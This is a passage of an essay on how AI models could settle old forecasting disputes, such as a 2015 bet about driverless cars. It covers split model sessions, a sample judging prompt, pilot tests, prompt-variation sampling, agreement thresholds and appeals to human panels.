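Some commercial arbitrators already use AI in disputes with a similar form. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider of private dispute resolution, opened an AI service for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both sides must agree to use it. The developers trained it on the association's past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts.

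The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties check the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page reports that early cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but these figures don't measure whether the awards were right.

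Others want to leave the human out. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) say that Arbitrus, the product they are selling, performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000.

An arbiter of old debates could borrow the association's idea of checked summaries and divide the work among separate sessions of the model:

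1. One session lists every relevant claim, with the passage it comes from. Each party checks that the list states their views fairly, because a verdict on a distorted claim is worthless to both.
2. Another session establishes the facts by answering narrow questions, such as how many driverless rides each company provided in late 2025, and where. It doesn't receive the letters, so neither side's account can steer the search.
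3. A session that has only documents from 2015 and earlier judges how reasonable each forecast and argument was at the time. It doesn't receive the facts about 2025, because telling a model to ignore an outcome works poorly.
4. A final session receives all of these results and compares the parties.

The parties check the list of claims in 2025, when they know what happened. Ana may remember her "very likely" as a cautious guess, and Ben may remember worrying about regulators all along. They should therefore have to support any correction with a passage from the letters. If one of them has died or won't take part, someone who shares their views can check the list instead.

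Dividing the work also shows where a verdict went wrong. If Ana loses because the fact sheet left out a Chinese company's rides, she can point to the missing line. But each added step is another chance for a mistake. If each of the four sessions is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be right only 81% of the time, so the checks between steps are important.

The American Arbitration Association doesn't show the parties the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. This may prevent them from lobbying the arbitrator over every sentence. But Ana and Ben want to learn who was right, so the arbiter could show them both a draft and accept one written objection from each. A fresh session could then assess the objections.

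### A model prompt

The prompt for the final session can be short, because the other sessions have done much of the work. The operators replace the writers' names with "Oak" and "Elm" throughout the file. A version for Ana and Ben might read:

> In 2015, Oak and Elm disagreed in letters about driverless cars. Someone who takes no side is asking for an assessment. The file contains the letters, a list of claims that both writers have checked, a fact sheet about the end of 2025, and a report on what was reasonable to expect in 2015.
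>
> 1. The disputed claim is that driverless cars would be "common" in big cities within ten years. List its reasonable readings and give them weights that add up to 1, based on what the letters show the claim's writer meant. Say which readings came true and add up their weights.
> 2. For each writer, say whether the file shows a general habit of overconfidence or underconfidence.
> 3. Give the probability that Oak understood the main obstacles better than Elm did. Consider explanations that neither of them proposed.
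>
> Answer the questions separately and do not name an overall winner. Support each answer with exact quotations from the file. If the file does not support an answer, write "cannot be determined" and say what is missing. That answer is as acceptable as any other.

For the run that uses a literal reading, the operators would change the first item so that the weights reflect what the words ordinarily meant in 2015.

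A few lines of code determine who made the better forecast, so the prompt omits that question. The code uses the answer to the first question and the probability ranges that a separate session has already assigned to "very likely" and "unlikely". This leaves the model less room to favor Ben's letters and then choose numbers to match.

The evidence for the choices in the prompt is uneven:

| Choice | Support |
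|---|---|
| Neutral, third-person request | Good evidence that models favour the person asking, but no test on old debates |
| Running both orders | Strong for older judges; newer ones need it less |
| A probability instead of a bare winner | Good, because irrelevant changes mostly reverse verdicts that had low confidence |
| Allowing "cannot be determined" | Some indirect evidence |
| Hiding names | Mixed, and models can recognise some writers anyway |
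| Exact quotations | Makes checking easier; little sign that it improves the verdict |
| Separate answers to the three questions | Plausible but untested |

The prompt allows the answer "cannot be determined" because models seldom decline to rule unprompted, as the resolvers built by Bosse and colleagues showed. Nakayashiki's neutral instruction succeeded, which gives some hope that this permission would help. But a model could also overuse the option to avoid hard cases, so the operators need to test whether it chooses that answer too often as well as too rarely.

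Asking the judge to support its reasons with quotations makes its answer easier to check. A simple program can search the file for each quotation and reject any answer that contains an invented passage. However, Katz and Zamir found that having to give reasons made little difference to models' decisions, although it did affect people's. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner also doubts that a model's stated reasons are what led to its decision.

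Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes a Quebec arbitration in which such a check would have caught the problem. The arbitrator had used an AI tool, and every legal citation in the award was made up. In April 2026 the court annulled the award and held that AI may assist an arbitrator but must not drive the decision. Ana and Ben can accept an AI's ruling on a friendly bet, but if they have bet a lot of money, they should find out whether a court would enforce the ruling.

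Separate answers are untested but cost almost nothing, and they may stop a model from letting its answer to one question colour the others.

### Pilot cases

Before giving the model the real letters, the operators should test the prompt on cases with known answers. They can invent short debates in which one side is clearly right but has the worse prose, the angrier tone or the less impressive job title. A few debates should have no answer, for instance because the prediction fits any outcome. If the model picks a winner in those, the prompt needs more work.

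If the judge gets 45 of 50 pilot cases right, its true accuracy on similar cases could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The operators should set half the cases aside while they adjust the prompt. Otherwise they may end up with a prompt that works only on the cases they used, a risk Spicer ran with his Asimov prompt.

The answer key also needs care. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models with retired judges who sentenced the same cases. It used the judges' average sentence as the standard, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct one. All the models came closer to that average than the judges did. But if the judges were all too harsh on some crime, a model that copied their harshness would score best. For pilot cases, it's better to use debates whose answers follow from facts in the file than ones on which a few experts happen to agree.

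### Four runs on Ana and Ben

Suppose the judge passes, and the operators run the prompt four times, varying which letters come first and which writer is Oak. Changing the labels also reverses the third question, so in two runs the model estimates the chance that Ana understood the obstacles better, and in the other two it estimates the chance that Ben did. The figures in this table are invented, and the last column shows every answer converted to Ben's chance.

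| Run | First letters | Ana's label | Degree of truth (q) | Better forecast | Ben understood obstacles better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana's | Oak | 0.40 | Ben | 78% |
| 2 | Ben's | Oak | 0.35 | Ben | 81% |
| 3 | Ana's | Elm | 0.65 | Ana | 72% |
| 4 | Ben's | Elm | 0.50 | Unclear | 76% |

The fifth column follows from the fourth under the same limits as before, with Ben winning below 0.425 and Ana above 0.6. All four runs resulted in "cannot be determined" on the second question.

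The arbiter should report that Ana's claim was partly true, with q between 0.35 and 0.65, and that it can't determine whose forecast was better. Averaging q would give 0.475 and hide that two runs favoured Ben and one favoured Ana. The four runs agree about the obstacles, and the arbiter can give Ben about a 77% chance of having understood them better. A judge that always favours doubters would produce the same agreement, so the operators should still run the test that swaps the two sides' positions.

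The quotations can help explain why the runs disagree. Suppose one of Ana's later letters says "you'll just call one", and only run 3 quotes it. That run would give a high weight to the reading in which people can hail a driverless car, while the others might have overlooked it. The operators can add the sentence to the list of claims, let both parties check the new list, and repeat all four runs. They should agree beforehand to do this only once, or the loser will keep finding new sentences to add.

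The labels may also matter. The average q is 0.375 when Ana is called Oak and 0.575 when she is called Elm. With only two runs of each kind, the gap could be ordinary variation, so the operators should repeat every version several times. If the gap remains, the judge is reacting to a meaningless name, and Ana and Ben should find another judge.

### Sampling many prompts and models

Even with the names and order balanced, the verdict could depend on how the prompt is phrased. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning substantially affected the performance of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Judgments about what words mean seem especially sensitive to such changes. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' readings of legal texts changed with the format of the question. An American appeals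 judge has already asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, which is much like asking whether driverless cars were "common".

Posner and Saran's results, by contrast, held up when they changed the prompt, probably because their case had a definite answer and they used newer models. So phrasing might matter little when the arbiter looks up ride figures, and more when it weighs possible meanings of "common".

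Gooen's opinion fuzzing would measure this. The user varies the model, the phrasing and the role the model plays, and then studies the spread of answers. *Opinion Fuzzing* uses the example of whether American solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. Combining twenty phrasings, five models and four roles, such as a climate investor and an energy policy analyst, gives 400 queries.

In his made-up results, the median estimate is 62% and the range is 35% to 85%. Asking whether the target is "achievable" raises the estimates by about 12 percentage points. The increase may not be a bias, because a country can fail to reach an achievable target. The phrasings all have to mean the same thing, or part of the spread will come from models correctly answering different questions. An arbiter's operators should let both parties approve the list of phrasings before anyone runs them.

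Gooen also suggests letting a model plan the sampling. It would begin with 50 varied queries, look for odd patterns, and use most of the remaining budget to find their causes. For Ana and Ben, it might find that one company's models give much higher values of q, then test whether a single sentence in the prompt is the cause.

He estimates that 400 short queries would cost between $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the model, assuming about 500 words of input per query. Forty pages of letters might contain 20,000 words, which would raise the highest figure to about $55. That is still cheap, and most queries could use only the passages relevant to "common".

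The best evidence for this kind of sampling comes from forecasting contests for AI bots. Gooen reports that 76% of the prize winners in a Metaculus contest in late 2024 combined the outputs of repeated calls to a model. We can't conclude much from this figure without knowing how many of the entrants who won nothing did the same. But an analysis of the contest held in the second quarter of 2025 found that combining forecasts had the second-largest positive effect on a bot's performance.

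Gooen acknowledges that if no model can answer the question correctly, the estimates may cluster tightly around a wrong answer. He also wants more testing before recommending simulated roles as a core part of the method. An arbiter should probably give its verdict without playing a role, since a model playing a technology sceptic could favour Ben because of that role rather than anything in the letters.

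With many runs, the parties need a rule for when the arbiter may name a winner. If they use four runs and require all four to agree, a judge with no real preference, whose runs are effectively coin tosses, will still name a winner one time in eight. If they use 20 runs and require at least 15 to agree, that happens only about 4% of the time, while a judge that favours one side in 85% of runs will still reach the threshold about 93% of the time. Raising the threshold to 18 would cut that 93% to about 40%, leaving many fairly clear cases undetermined.

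These percentages measure how settled the judge is, not how often it's right. The parties can choose the threshold based on whether they would mind an undeserved win more than having no winner.

### Appeal to people

Posner has said that in a close case he wants "a human to flip the coin", so that people can argue about it. Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, go further, arguing that language models are not yet fit for interpretive work in judges' chambers. When their argument starts, Ana and Ben could name three people, and a few substitutes, to hear appeals against the arbiter's rulings.

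Each judge in the Covid debate worked for about 100 hours, so the panel should receive only the disputed step instead of rehearing the whole case. In the invented runs, that step is deciding what Ana meant by "common". Each panel member can read her letters and assign weights to the possible meanings before learning what the AI decided or how the weights would affect the result. Three people could do this in an afternoon. The case has a winner if their weights put q clearly on one side of the contested range, and it stays undetermined if their weights are as scattered as the model's were.

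People aren't necessarily better judges than models. The federal judges in the Kansas and Nebraska case did no better than chance by the study's standard, and Katz and Zamir found that people's decisions varied much more than the models' did. A panel also knows how 2025 turned out. It shouldn't reopen findings that both sides accepted at an earlier step, or replace clear wording with what it thinks a sensible person would have written. Its job is to choose among readings that the text leaves open. Ana and Ben may find it easier to accept that choice from three people they picked themselves.
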